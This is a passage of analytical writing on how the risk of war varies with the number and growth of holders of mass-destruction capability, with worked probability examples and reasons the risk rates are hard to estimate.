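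The risk of war depends on growth in the number of holders as well as on the number itself. Waltz notes that a strong state may want to attack a weaker rival before it catches up. If each new holder's arrival carried a one-off 2 percent chance of such a preventive war, going from 2 holders to 11 would carry a total chance of about 17 percent. That danger would end once the number settled at 11, so the risk of war could be highest while the number was still growing.

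The risk of war need not rise steadily with the number of holders. It could fall between one holder and two, jump each time a new holder appeared, and level off if later holders were weak, had few enemies or behaved more cautiously. An increase from 11 to 29 holders would matter most if the newcomers were groups that could cause mass destruction and did not fear retaliation.

### Why the rates are hard to set

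- **Undeterrable actors:** The behaviour of governments that fear retaliation reveals almost nothing about *p* for a group that does not.
- **Mistaken attribution:** A victim that blames the wrong holder for a cyber or biological attack could start a war between two actors that had no quarrel, so a pair's *q* depends partly on what others do.
- **The historical record:** Eighty years without a nuclear war would happen about one time in twenty even if the yearly risk had been 3.7 percent, so the record since 1945 cannot separate the rates in the table from much lower ones.
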